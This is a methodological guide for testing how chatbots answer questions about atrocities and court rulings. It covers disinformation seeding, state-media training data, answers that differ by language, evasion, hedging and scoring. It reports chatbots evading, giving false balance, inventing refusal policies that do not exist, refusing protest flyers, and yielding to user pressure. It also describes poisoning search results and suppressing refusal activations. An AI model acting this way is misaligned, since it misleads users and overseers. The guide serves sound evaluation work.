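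They also criticise NewsGuard's audit for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, for not publishing its full prompts and coding scheme, and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The last criticism is hard to assess. NewsGuard did distinguish between the two, since The Decoder's breakdown of the audit lists answers that identified the story as disinformation separately, at 48.2 per cent of the total, but outsiders cannot check how NewsGuard classified the answers without seeing them and the prompts.

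The 5 per cent figure is good evidence against treating one answer in three as the normal rate, though 13 English prompts on a single day are too few to establish the actual rate. Alyukov and colleagues' argument about causes is weaker. They reason that successful seeding would lead chatbots to cite Pravda sites on all kinds of subjects. But citations confined to obscure subjects are also consistent with deliberate seeding, because anyone trying to influence a search gains most where nobody else has written. They accept that someone may create a data void on purpose. Lawfare treats the explanations as compatible, attributing some failures to stories that drifted into search results and others to direct attempts to corrupt the systems.

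Companies should identify and block the network if seeding is the main cause, but if the main cause is gaps in coverage, blocking 150 sites will leave the subject just as thinly covered, and the remedy is more reporting. According to NPR, a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, a result that either side could cite.

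When marking a single answer, how it presents the source matters more than the motive. In about a third of the cases where a chatbot cited a Pravda site without supporting the claim, the answer presented the site as one of several "conflicting reports". That is false balance if the other reports are well supported. The checker should also search for reliable coverage of the same point and record when there is none, since the right answer may then be that nobody has established it.

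### Rerunning the question with fixed documents

To find out which step failed, the checker can switch off search, open a fresh chat, paste in a small set of documents and ask the same question. For the Myanmar vote, the set could contain paragraph 646 of the judgment, a news report and the Myanmar government's statement.

| Answer with live search | Answer with fixed documents | Most likely explanation |
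|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The search missed the right documents or ranked them too low |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model misread the documents or overrode them |
| Right | Wrong | The fixed set lacks something that the search found |
| Right | Right | No fault in this test |

A model overrides its documents when it relies on its training or its own reasoning instead. Suzgun and colleagues traced 8.2 per cent of all errors to this, and 21.2 per cent of the errors made by Gemini 3 Pro. Running the question again without search or documents helps to identify the problem. If the model repeats a wrong answer, the mistake probably came from the model itself. The links under a correct answer may have contributed little if the model gives the same answer without them.

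Giving a model good documents can greatly improve its answers. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which researchers gave models summaries of fact checks by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, along with the claims they had to judge. The best set-up reached a macro F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1 and averages performance over the possible verdicts, so a model cannot score well by always choosing the most common one. But a summary of a fact check usually contains the verdict, so this task was easier than extracting a finding from a long court judgment.

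The checker can then change one document at a time. Adding a partisan article shows how much it changes the model's answer, and removing the court's judgment shows whether the model says the ruling is missing or supplies one anyway. The checker needs to run each version several times, with the documents in a different order each time, because earlier research cited by Triedman and Shmatikov found that larger models favour whatever comes last.

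Whoever chooses the documents can also decide the result. If a set about Gaza contains four reports from one side and a short denial from the other, almost any model will give a lopsided answer, mostly because of the set rather than the model. The checker should therefore fix the set before running the test, include the best statement of each party's position, and publish the list with the results. Users get answers based on live search, so the checker should report the score with fixed documents alongside the ordinary score, not in place of it.

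## Working out what training data and language contributed

Rerunning a question without search or documents can show that a mistake comes from the model itself, but not how the model came to make it. Most companies don't publish their training text, so a checker has to infer its influence from how answers change between languages, products and models, even though some of those changes have other causes.

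### Three causes that look alike

Suppose someone asks a chatbot in Russian about Bucha, a town near Kyiv where Russian soldiers killed civilians in March 2022, and it replies that nobody knows who was responsible. The user can't tell from the reply alone what caused it. The training text could explain it, since many Russian-language pages repeat the Kremlin's claim that Ukraine staged the massacre. Post-training could too, if the people who rated the model's answers preferred vague ones about wars. Or the company may have added a filter, a separate program that checks the question or the finished answer and blocks or replaces it.

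A filter is occasionally visible. In January 2026 the Policy Genome project published a test that put seven questions linked to Russian disinformation to six chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Nilsson-Julien reports in *Russia's war in Ukraine* that when the Russian chatbot Alice was asked whether the Bucha massacre was staged, it first answered correctly in English, then replaced its answer with a statement that it could not respond. The model could evidently produce the right answer, so a filter is the most likely explanation. Alice's answers in Russian, which mostly followed Kremlin lines, are harder to explain because any of the three causes could have produced them.

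The same test found that DeepSeek endorsed Kremlin propaganda in two of its seven Russian answers (29 per cent) and gave misleading facts in one (14 per cent). DeepSeek did better in English and Ukrainian, which suggests that language matters, but two answers could easily come out differently if the test were repeated.

Developers also decide which text goes into training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers filter Russian-language pages on certain topics. They reason that Russian law suppresses rival views on matters such as LGBT rights, so the pages still available over-represent the state's position. If such a model rejects the Kremlin's account in Russian, a checker learns something about the developers' choices but very little about what the Russian-language web contains.

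### What the text contains, and in which language

Models answer questions more accurately when many training documents cover the subject. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues measured this in 2023 by counting the training documents relevant to each trivia question in their tests. The largest model in their main comparison answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55 per cent when there were around ten thousand. Many thousands of documents describe the fall of Srebrenica, but only a few dozen may describe a single acquittal on one count of an indictment, and most of those will be in English or French.

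Who wrote the documents also varies by language. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched for state media articles in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public collections of web pages for training language models. They used the State Media Monitor database to separate outlets whose content the government controls from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC.

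| Language | Share of all pages that come from state media | Share of those from state-controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

Hausa and Serbian have the same share of state media, but nearly all the Hausa pages come from outlets that the database classes as independent. Russian and Chinese state media publish a great deal but supply only 1.0 and 0.2 per cent of the pages in their languages, because there is so much other text.

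In English, state media's share was between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent in most crawls. Within that share, the proportion from controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Most of the last jump came from independent publishers blocking crawlers, which removed their pages while the controlled outlets' pages stayed. The team applied the 2025 labels to every year, so Voice of America counts as controlled throughout. With the 2022 labels, the proportion rose from 33 to 82 per cent.

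The two sides in a dispute can also differ greatly in how much they publish for foreign readers. Li and colleagues compared articles from state-controlled outlets in Russia and Ukraine and counted 215,984 in English from Russia but only 4,066 from Ukraine. The counts in the countries' own languages were much closer, at 31,000 and 17,951. Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", and Ukrainian ones that Russia annexed it. These counts don't show that English training text favours Russia on Crimea, because they leave out private newspapers, encyclopaedias and court documents, which far outnumber both sets.

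These figures describe public collections, and no outsider knows exactly what went into ChatGPT or Claude. They also give state media's share of all web pages, including recipes and football results. Its share of pages about a particular war could be many times higher.

### Repetition that passes for corroboration

An answer drawn from training text has no links, so a checker cannot trace it back to independent sources. During training, each copy of a statement strengthens the same associations, whether the copies come from separate witnesses or from one press release. For instance, Myanmar's officials claimed in 2017 that Rohingya villagers had burned down their own homes. If two hundred sites copied that statement, a model may have trained on two hundred documents that all rest on one source with a stake in the matter.

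Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, measured this kind of copying in Chinese. They started with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts, and nearly 200,000 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes officially approved content. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training collection, for pages that shared many five-word sequences with those articles.

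About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64 per cent of the total. Among pages that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the keyword. Only 12 per cent of the matching pages came from a known government or news site. The rest were on other sites, so a filter that blocks official addresses would miss them, and a reader would not recognise the wording as the state's.

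Copying affects independent journalism too. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media via causal inference of quotation propagation* estimates how often one Russian outlet repeats a quotation because another has used it. On average, the state-controlled outlets accounted for 24.2 per cent of such repetitions by other Russian outlets, and for 24.7 per cent at the radio station Echo of Moscow. When an independent outlet quotes an official, his words appear in the training text again, even if the outlet quotes him to contradict him.

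Even a carefully built training dataset can include the same article several times. FineWeb excludes duplicates within each web crawl but not across crawls. Li and colleagues' 118 million state-media articles would shrink to 58 million without duplicates.

### How Waight and colleagues link documents to answers

Finding propaganda in a public collection doesn't show that a commercial model trained on it, much less that it changed the model's answers. Waight and colleagues made the connection in stages.

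The researchers first looked for traces of the documents in commercial models. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were especially typical of the state-coordinated articles, gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the output closely matched the rest. It did for between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The models' training data therefore probably included these texts or copies of them.

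To test whether such text changes answers, the team further trained Llama 2, a publicly downloadable model that had been trained on very little Chinese. One version was trained on scripted news, another on state-controlled news on similar topics that the government had not scripted, and another on other Chinese web pages. All then went through the same post-training in English. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's in nearly 80 per cent of cases. The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but by less.

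The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" illustrate the size of the change. The original model answered yes, as did the version trained on 64,000 general web pages. The version trained on the same number of scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

This experiment is the best evidence that the text itself matters, because the researchers changed the documents and kept post-training the same. But it may exaggerate the effect, because models are influenced more by text they see late in training, and the new articles came last. Commercial models are also much larger and train on far more varied text. The researchers repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1, but nobody outside OpenAI can run it on ChatGPT.

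For commercial models, the researchers therefore checked whether answers were more favourable in Chinese than in English, as they expected from the experiment. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that the nine judges could not tell the original language. The judges chose the answer from the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time on questions about China and 52.8 per cent of the time, close to chance, on other questions. The other questions were a control for the possibility that the model simply sounds more positive about everything in Chinese.

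They then tested 37 countries where at least 70 per cent of the speakers of the country's main language live. The less free a country's press, the more often its main language produced answers favourable to its rulers, compared with English. Good Authority describes a repeat of this test on GPT-5.5 and 38 countries that found the same pattern, so the effect is not confined to old models. This is still a correlation, and countries with little press freedom may also have less text online and receive less attention from the people who do post-training.

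The studies measured how favourable answers were, not how accurate. For example, an answer saying that the ICJ rejected the incitement claim against Myanmar is more favourable to Myanmar than one saying that the court upheld it, and it is also correct. Most of the prompts concerned leaders, institutions and political systems, so the results are a reason to test accountability questions in several languages, but they do not provide an error rate for those questions.

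### Denialist claims about four atrocities

Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial*, did test accuracy, on questions much closer to legal accountability. For each of four atrocities, specialists wrote nine questions based on common denialist claims, such as the claim that the West invented the Holodomor, the famine of 1932–33 in Soviet Ukraine. In November 2024, the team put the questions to five models in English and one other language, asking for a yes or no with reasons. They used programming interfaces (APIs), which did not then search the web by default, so the answers came from the models alone.

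| Atrocity | Second language, with its share of web content | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Holodomor | Ukrainian, 0.44% | 2 of 90 |
| Holocaust | German, 1.8% | 5 of 90 |
| Genocide against the Tutsi in Rwanda | French, 3.05% | 10 of 90 |
| Cambodian genocide | Khmer, 0.12% | 20 of 100 |

Eighteen of the 20 errors about Cambodia came from Khmer prompts. The error rate was 33 per cent in Khmer and 4 per cent in English for the same questions. Several Khmer answers blamed Vietnam for the killings or described the Khmer Rouge leaders as patriots, both familiar claims in Cambodian politics.

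Some of the errors in Khmer arose because Mixtral, one of the five models, could barely answer in the language, not because the models had learned denial from Khmer pages. Mixtral left some answers blank and replied to one question with "Angkor Wat", the name of a temple. When the team repeated the test four months later, six of its wrong Khmer answers had become right. A language's share of the web is a poor predictor of errors on its own. Ukrainian also has a small share, yet the models did about as well in it as in English.

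In both English and French, nearly every model answered incorrectly when asked whether the UN tribunal for Rwanda had convicted Théoneste Bagosora, a colonel often called the mastermind of the genocide, of conspiracy to commit genocide. The tribunal convicted him of genocide and crimes against humanity but not of conspiracy. Only ChatGPT in English and Claude in French answered correctly. Many texts link Bagosora to planning the genocide, and far fewer mention the ruling on the conspiracy charge, so a model that follows the majority of texts would probably make this error. Deniers cite this acquittal to argue that nobody planned the genocide, which is a reason to report it accurately and alongside the convictions.

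Some of the marking is questionable. The list of expected answers gives "no" for whether the Khmer Rouge committed genocide against the Vietnamese in Cambodia, although Ulloa and colleagues note that the Cambodian tribunal found the Khmer Rouge did. This may be a misprint. They also expected "yes" to the question of whether "genocide" accurately describes the mass killing under the Khmer Rouge. Claude answered in Khmer that the term was "not entirely correct" because the killers had not targeted a particular ethnic group, and this was counted against it. That answer wrongly leaves out the Vietnamese and the Cham, a Muslim minority. But most of the victims were ethnic Khmer, and the tribunal did not treat their deaths as genocide, so a simple "yes" is also inaccurate.

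The Holocaust results are also easy to misread. Llama and Mixtral answered yes in English but no in German when asked whether "genocide" describes the killing of Europe's Jews. Someone who looked only at the yes or no would have recorded both German answers as denial. Ulloa and colleagues suggest that German writers use the word less for the Holocaust because they consider it inadequate. The reason given in Llama's answer was that the question dated the killing to 1930–1950.

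### Death tolls in Arabic and Hebrew

Christoph Steinert and Daniel Kazenwadel repeatedly asked ChatGPT in Arabic and Hebrew how many people had died in 50 randomly chosen airstrikes. According to the University of Zurich's *User Language Distorts ChatGPT Information on Armed Conflicts* (2024), the Arabic figures were 34 per cent higher on average. When describing Israeli strikes in Gaza, the Arabic answers mentioned civilian casualties more than twice as often as the Hebrew answers, and mentioned children being killed six times as often. The researchers found the same pattern when they asked in Turkish and Kurdish about Turkish strikes on Kurdish targets. ChatGPT was also more likely to deny that a strike had happened when they asked in the attacker's language.

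The model and the questions stayed the same, so the difference must have something to do with language. Training text is the most plausible source, since Arabic and Hebrew media report the same strikes differently, and a filter is unlikely to raise a death toll by a third. The comparison cannot show which figure is closer to the truth, because the gap would look the same if the Arabic numbers were too high, the Hebrew numbers were too low, or ChatGPT was guessing in both languages.

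### When the real difference is search

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, compared chatbots' answers in English and Persian in March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. The ADL's *Lost in Translation* draws on 800 responses from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. When asked whether Iran spreads antisemitism, Gemini nearly always said yes in English but rarely did in Persian. When asked whether recent American behaviour had been "Jewlike", it called the term antisemitic in English, but in Persian it usually discussed geopolitics instead.

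ADL attributes the second result to Persian training text, where the word is a common insult that writers seldom comment on. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the researchers did not examine any training text, and less post-training in Persian could also explain the result.

Other differences in the ADL study probably come from search. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links, while its Persian answers had none. Some Persian answers treated the war as hypothetical, though it had begun on 28 February. All four models were released before that date, so any English answer that named the war must have drawn on newer pages. The systems seem to have often searched for English questions and answered Persian ones from training alone. Companies can fix this difference without changing the training text, and a tester who had switched search off for both languages would not have seen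 it.

The method also has weaknesses. Gemini translated the Persian answers into English, a native speaker checked a sample of only 20, and the analysts evidently knew which answers were which. ADL says it applied a Western framework for identifying antisemitism. Its description is also slightly inconsistent, because putting eight prompts to four models in two languages, ten times each, would give 640 responses. The missing links can easily be counted, but judgements about "softer" language depend much more on the reader.

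### Models from different countries

Testers often compare an American model with a Chinese or Russian one and attribute any difference to national training data. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* explains that this is unsafe because the region where a company works affects the languages it supports and the moderation rules it follows, as well as its choice of training text. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes between bias inherited from training data and restrictions required by a government. China's rules require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, so a Chinese model's silence on a subject may reflect the law even if its training text covered the subject well.

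Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and found DeepSeek's answers more favourable to China for 99 per cent of prompts, in English as well as Chinese. A gap that large in both languages suggests the company did something that affected the whole model. The cause might be post-training, data selection or both, but the comparison does not show which.

In the Hibrid.info study of 100 prompts, by contrast, Mehmeti reports that ChatGPT and DeepSeek often used very similar wording, especially about Kosovo, while Alice differed from both in wording and emphasis. ChatGPT and DeepSeek may have been trained on the same pages, or DeepSeek may have been trained partly on ChatGPT's output. Either way, their agreement does not count as confirmation from two independent sources, even though they come from rival countries.

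Alice behaved differently from one Balkan country to the next. Training text doesn't change when a user crosses a border, so differences that follow the user's location must come from something else, such as a filter, a local version of the product or user information the company adds to the prompt. The differences could also be random, as the team asked only three questions. Mehmeti says the study found no proof of direct coordination between developers and political actors.

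### Running the comparison

The most useful tests change one thing at a time and keep the wording, the date and the version of the model the same.

| What the checker changes | What a consistent difference suggests | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Language, with search off | Text or post-training in that language affects the answer | Which of the two it was, and which answer is right |
| Search on or off | Retrieved pages change the answer | Why the model answers as it does without them |
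| The company's app or a downloaded copy of the same model | The app adds a filter or extra instructions | Whether the two versions are really identical |
| A model before or after post-training | Post-training changed the answer | Which instructions or ratings caused the change |
| A model from another country | The companies made different choices | Whether the choices concerned data, languages or rules |

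A checker can compare an app with a downloaded copy only if the company releases its model, as DeepSeek and Meta have done. Some companies also release the model as it was before post-training. That version continues text instead of answering questions, so the checker gives it the start of a sentence, such as "In 2007 the International Court of Justice ruled that the killings at Srebrenica", and reads several continuations.

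To test a model on Srebrenica, for example, the checker asks in English and Serbian, with search off, whether courts have found that the killings were genocide. The checker asks each version ten times, each in a new chat. A native speaker should write the Serbian version and look for loaded words. Ulloa and colleagues had to test two Khmer words for "Vietnamese" because one of them is an insult, and a model may respond to an insult with the views of the people who use it. Whoever marks the answers should see them all in one language, in random order.

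If the model leaves out the Srebrenica genocide finding more often in Serbian, the checker asks a control question in both languages about a matter in which Serbia has no stake, such as what the tribunal for Rwanda decided about Bagosora. If the Serbian answers about Rwanda are equally poor, that suggests the model is generally weaker in Serbian. If only the answers about Srebrenica are worse, the Serbian training text or the post-training on that subject is a more likely cause.

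A small gap is harder to interpret, because similarities between languages can hide the influence of one country's media. Serbian is very close to Bosnian and Croatian, so a model answering in Serbian can also draw on Bosnian pages, most of which call the killings genocide. In the Llama experiment, extra training in simplified Chinese also changed answers in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with it.

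FineWeb-2 is public, so the checker can then extract the Serbian pages that mention Srebrenica, count them by publisher, remove copies and read a random sample to see how many report the court findings. Finding the model's exact wording on dozens of state-media pages is good evidence that the claim was available to learn, but not proof, because the model's own training data may have excluded those pages.

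The checker can search the training text of a few models. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models along with the text they trained on, and its OLMoTrace tool finds long passages in an answer that appear word for word in that text. A match shows where the wording occurs, but the model may have learned the claim from other pages that put it differently. Results for OLMo don't apply to ChatGPT, which had different post-training and may have trained on other documents.

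Even after all these tests, the cause may stay unclear, so the checker should publish only what they observed. For example, they could report that "without search, the model left out the genocide finding in seven of ten Serbian answers and one of ten English answers," which others can repeat. Nobody should rely on an explanation such as "the model learned Serbian propaganda" until the checker has asked the control question, searched the training text and checked for filters.

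## Telling evasion from genuine uncertainty

Suppose a model answers ten questions about Srebrenica in Serbian, leaves the genocide finding out of seven answers, and writes in most of those seven that "the legal classification of these events remains disputed". That could be evasion, or the model could have learned too little from Serbian text about the case to give a firmer answer. To narrow down the cause, the checker first asks whether the reference answer treats the question as settled and whether the model's answer commits to a position.

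| | The answer commits | The answer hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Settled: did Bosnian Serb forces commit genocide at Srebrenica? | "Yes, two international courts found that they did." Correct | "Opinions differ." Evasion or ignorance |
| Open: has Israel committed genocide in Gaza? | "Yes, the ICJ has found so" or "No, the ICJ has cleared it." Overclaiming | "The ICJ has not ruled. A UN commission concluded in 2025 that it had, and Israel denies it." Correct |

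Most of the difficulty is in the top right-hand box, because a model that is withholding an answer can use the same words as a model that has none. A model can also be evasive when the question is open. The answer "Gaza is a complex and sensitive subject" avoids overclaiming, but it omits the UN commission's conclusion, the arrest warrants and Israel's reply, all of which are on record.

### Forms of evasion

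The examples below all respond to the question about Srebrenica in the table above.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't discuss this topic." |
| Change of subject | Three paragraphs on the break-up of Yugoslavia and none on the killings |
| Vague hedge | "Terrible things happened in that war, and many people suffered." |
| False balance | "Some call it genocide, while others reject the term." |
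| Omission | An accurate account of the killings that never mentions a court |

An answer can create false balance, just as it can omit something important, even when every sentence in it is true, so the marker has to look at how much weight the answer gives each side.

Researchers studied evasion in political interviews before chatbots existed. Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 6*, cite work by Peter Bull, who found that politicians gave explicit replies to between 39 and 46 per cent of questions in televised interviews, compared with 70 to 89 per cent for other people. They ran a competition to build programs that detect evasion, for which they collected 3,445 questions and responses from 287 interviews with American presidents, from George W. Bush to Joe Biden. Trained annotators gave each response one of nine labels.

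*ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), a paper by one of the competing teams, describes how the nine labels fit into three classes. An explicit answer is a clear reply. Declining to answer, claiming ignorance and asking for clarification are clear non-replies. The other five labels are classed as ambivalent and cover responses that only imply an answer, stay too general, dodge the question, deflect to another point or answer only part of what the interviewer asked.

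In the training data, 59 per cent of responses were ambivalent, 31 per cent were clear replies and only 10 per cent were clear non-replies, according to *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026). If chatbots behave at all like presidents, a checker who counts only refusals will miss most of the evasion. The winning program also offers a useful hint about procedure. It chose one of the nine detailed labels first and read the broad class off that label, which worked better than judging clarity directly. It reached a macro F1 score of 0.89 on the three classes, but only 0.68 on the nine labels. A human marker can do the same by naming the form of evasion before deciding how clear the answer was. (The human annotators rarely confused a clear reply with a non-reply, but disagreed more about the ambivalent responses.)

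The scheme needs two changes before it suits chatbots. It has no label for false balance, probably because a president in an interview argues his own side and rarely lists other views. It also treats "I don't know" as a non-reply whether or not the speaker knows the answer. Thomas and colleagues warn against using the labels to judge anyone's honesty.

A set of labels written for language models helps with the second problem. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a model judge sorts responses into "answer", "unanswerable" and "abstain". "Unanswerable" means that the response says there is too little information for anyone to answer. "Abstain" covers other ways of declining, such as "I'd rather not discuss this", which makes no claim about whether the question can be answered. The judge has to ignore whether the question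 can be answered, but the checker can look that up in the reference answer. The checker can then mark a response as false if it calls the Srebrenica question unanswerable, while a response that calls the Gaza question unanswerable until the ICJ rules is close to correct.

### Refusals and the reasons given for them

Models often explain why they are refusing, but the explanation is poor evidence of the cause. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* contains several examples. The Board, which reviews decisions about content on Meta's platforms, tested ten commercial models from six companies in March 2026. When it asked for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders, the models refused 14 per cent of requests about places that allow such criticism and 34 per cent of requests about places that restrict it. The Board sent its requests from Australia to servers that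 were mostly in the United States, so the restrictive countries' laws did not apply where it was working. (Whether such a gap amounts to a double standard is a separate matter.)

Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, citing that country's laws against insulting the monarchy. In other responses, models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders such as Xi Jinping, although the same models then wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles. As far as the Board could tell, no such policy existed. A model generates its explanation the same way it generates the rest of its text, so a checker should record the stated rule and test it with another request the rule should cover.

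The Board also asked the models whether people should support or protest against particular governments. The models were more likely to advise against protesting when the government was restrictive, often mentioning the danger to the protester. Counting refusals would have missed this difference, because refusal rates did not differ significantly between the two groups of countries.

The test used few prompts, and the Board says it cannot identify the cause of the differences. Refusing to write a protest flyer also differs from withholding a fact, since a model might refuse the flyer and still report accurately what UN investigators concluded about the same government. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* comes closer to testing factual answers. It found that Chinese models refused questions about Chinese politics more often than foreign models did, and that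 their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate. A short reply that omits the sensitive part is evasive, and the user gets no sign that anything is missing.

### Where genuine uncertainty comes from

An answer about accountability can be uncertain because evidence is missing, the law is unsettled, a ruling is pending or the model lacks the knowledge. A reference answer records the first three, so the checker can see whether a hedge matches one of them.

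Reference answers do not show what the model itself does not know. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains which facts a model is likely to lack. A model can learn the pattern behind some facts, such as spellings, but it can only get arbitrary facts right, such as a stranger's birthday, if it has learned each one. The paper shows, in a simplified mathematical setting, that after its first stage of training a model will give false answers at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of arbitrary facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

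A model cannot work out the ICJ's vote on the incitement claim against Myanmar from anything else it has learned, just as it cannot work out a person's birthday. A model without search is therefore being appropriately cautious when it writes "I'm not certain of the vote on incitement," even though the vote is a matter of record. The same caution about whether the court ruled on Srebrenica at all would be suspicious.

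The wording of a hedge may not show the reason for it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that models have no mechanism for separating what they don't know from ambiguity in the question. A model can therefore write "this is disputed" when "I have little information about this" would be accurate, and the checker has to look beyond the answer to tell the two apart.

### Six tests for a hedge

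The tests below start with the cheapest. None of them is conclusive, so a checker should look for agreement between several.

The checker first looks at whether the hedge says what is unknown and what would settle it. "The ICJ has not ruled on Gaza, and Israel's last written pleading is due in May 2029" says both, unlike "It depends on your perspective," which says neither. But a model can also describe a specific gap that doesn't exist. "The ICJ has yet to rule on Myanmar" names the missing ruling and the court that would give it, but has been wrong since 19 November 2026. The checker therefore has to check each stated gap like any other claim.

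Next, the checker breaks the question into its component facts and asks about each in a new chat. For Srebrenica, these would be who killed the prisoners, whether a court has ruled, what the court decided about intent, and whether it named the army responsible. If the model answers all of them correctly but hedges on the full question, it had the facts it needed to answer and didn't use them. This test can mislead when the question is open. A model may correctly report the death toll in Gaza, the commission's report and the warrants, and still have good reason not to conclude that the campaign was genocide, because people dispute whether the facts show intent.

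A third test is to ask again. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that he usually gets a better response when he asks a chatbot to look at the evidence and the sources and summarise them. If the second answer takes a position and the system has found no new documents, the first was probably evasive. If search is on, the improvement may come from a second search. Models also tend to change their answers when users sound dissatisfied. To control for this, the checker can send the same follow-up after the model has correctly hedged on an open question. If the model then says that Israel has, or has not, been found responsible, it is responding to pressure, and its firmer answer on Srebrenica is little evidence that its first answer was evasive.

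The fourth test asks the same question many times and measures how far the answers disagree. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed a measure called semantic entropy for this in 2024. A program groups the answers that mean the same thing, however they are worded, and calculates

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all give the vote on Myanmar as nine to six, H is 0. If five say nine to six, three say ten to five and two say unanimous, H is about 1.5. If all ten differ, it is about 3.3. High values suggest that the model is guessing.

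However, ten identical hedges also score 0, so the checker should first tell the model to give its single best answer. If those answers agree and are correct, the model probably didn't hedge out of ignorance. The answers can also agree and be wrong, because a model that learned a common error will repeat it every time.

In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried a simpler version of this check on 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Their published scores imply the following results, as percentages of all questions.

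| Model | Right, without the check | Wrong, without the check | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

Disagreement between two samples was a good warning sign. Acting on it lost Gemini 3 Pro ten percentage points of correct answers but avoided nineteen points of errors. Gemini still gave consistent but wrong answers to 9 per cent of the questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so for 20 per cent.

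The fifth test is calibration. The checker asks for a probability with each answer, then compares the probabilities with the results on questions that have since been resolved. If a model gives 80 per cent for each of 50 statements about court decisions, about 40 should turn out right, though anything from 35 to 45 could easily be chance if the statements are unrelated. A model with only 30 right is overconfident, while one with 49 right expresses more doubt than its results justify. That excess doubt could reflect evasion, or post-training that rewarded caution about everything.

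The weakness is the shortage of questions, because international courts issue few judgments. Several findings in one judgment also tend to depend on each other, so they don't count as independent tests. If a model gives a 70 per cent chance of a genocide finding in the Myanmar case, that one ruling can't show whether 70 per cent was the right figure. The checker also has to switch off search and use a version of the model whose training text ends before the ruling, so that it can't have already read the result.

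The last test uses a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes as it processes a sentence, so only researchers with access to those values can run it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that activations carry signals about whether a statement is accurate. Researchers can record activations for statements known to be true or false, train a small program to tell the two apart, and apply it to a statement that the model denies or avoids. They can also find the pattern of activations that accompanies a refusal and suppress it. Studies of censored Chinese models have used such methods, and in some cases the models then gave accurate accounts of subjects they normally avoid, such as the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

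Signals inside the model are the most direct evidence that an answer withholds something, but people can examine them only in models they can download. These signals may also reflect how often a statement appears in the training text, which is a poor guide to truth on subjects where a government has spread many copies of its own account. If a separate filter replaces the finished answer, the signals will not show it.

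### Scoring answers and abstentions

The rule for scoring a set of answers determines whether guessing helps a model. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model that guesses therefore never scores worse than one that admits doubt, and companies compete on these scores. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that this is a main reason false answers survive post-training.

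They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose chance of being right is p can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so a model does best by answering when it clears the threshold and abstaining when it doesn't. The table shows the expected score for a model that is 60 per cent sure of its answer.

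| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The 2025 paper lists the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3, which Kalai and colleagues use in the 2026 version. A penalty of 2 sets the threshold at two-thirds instead of 0.75.

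The penalty for wrong answers can change which model ranks higher. On a test of 20 questions about ICJ votes, one model might answer all of them and get 15 right, while another answers 12, gets 11 right and abstains on the rest. With no penalty, the first model wins by 15 points to 11. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the second wins by 8 to 0. The second model is more useful to a journalist who will print its answers unchecked, though the first may suit a researcher who checks everything.

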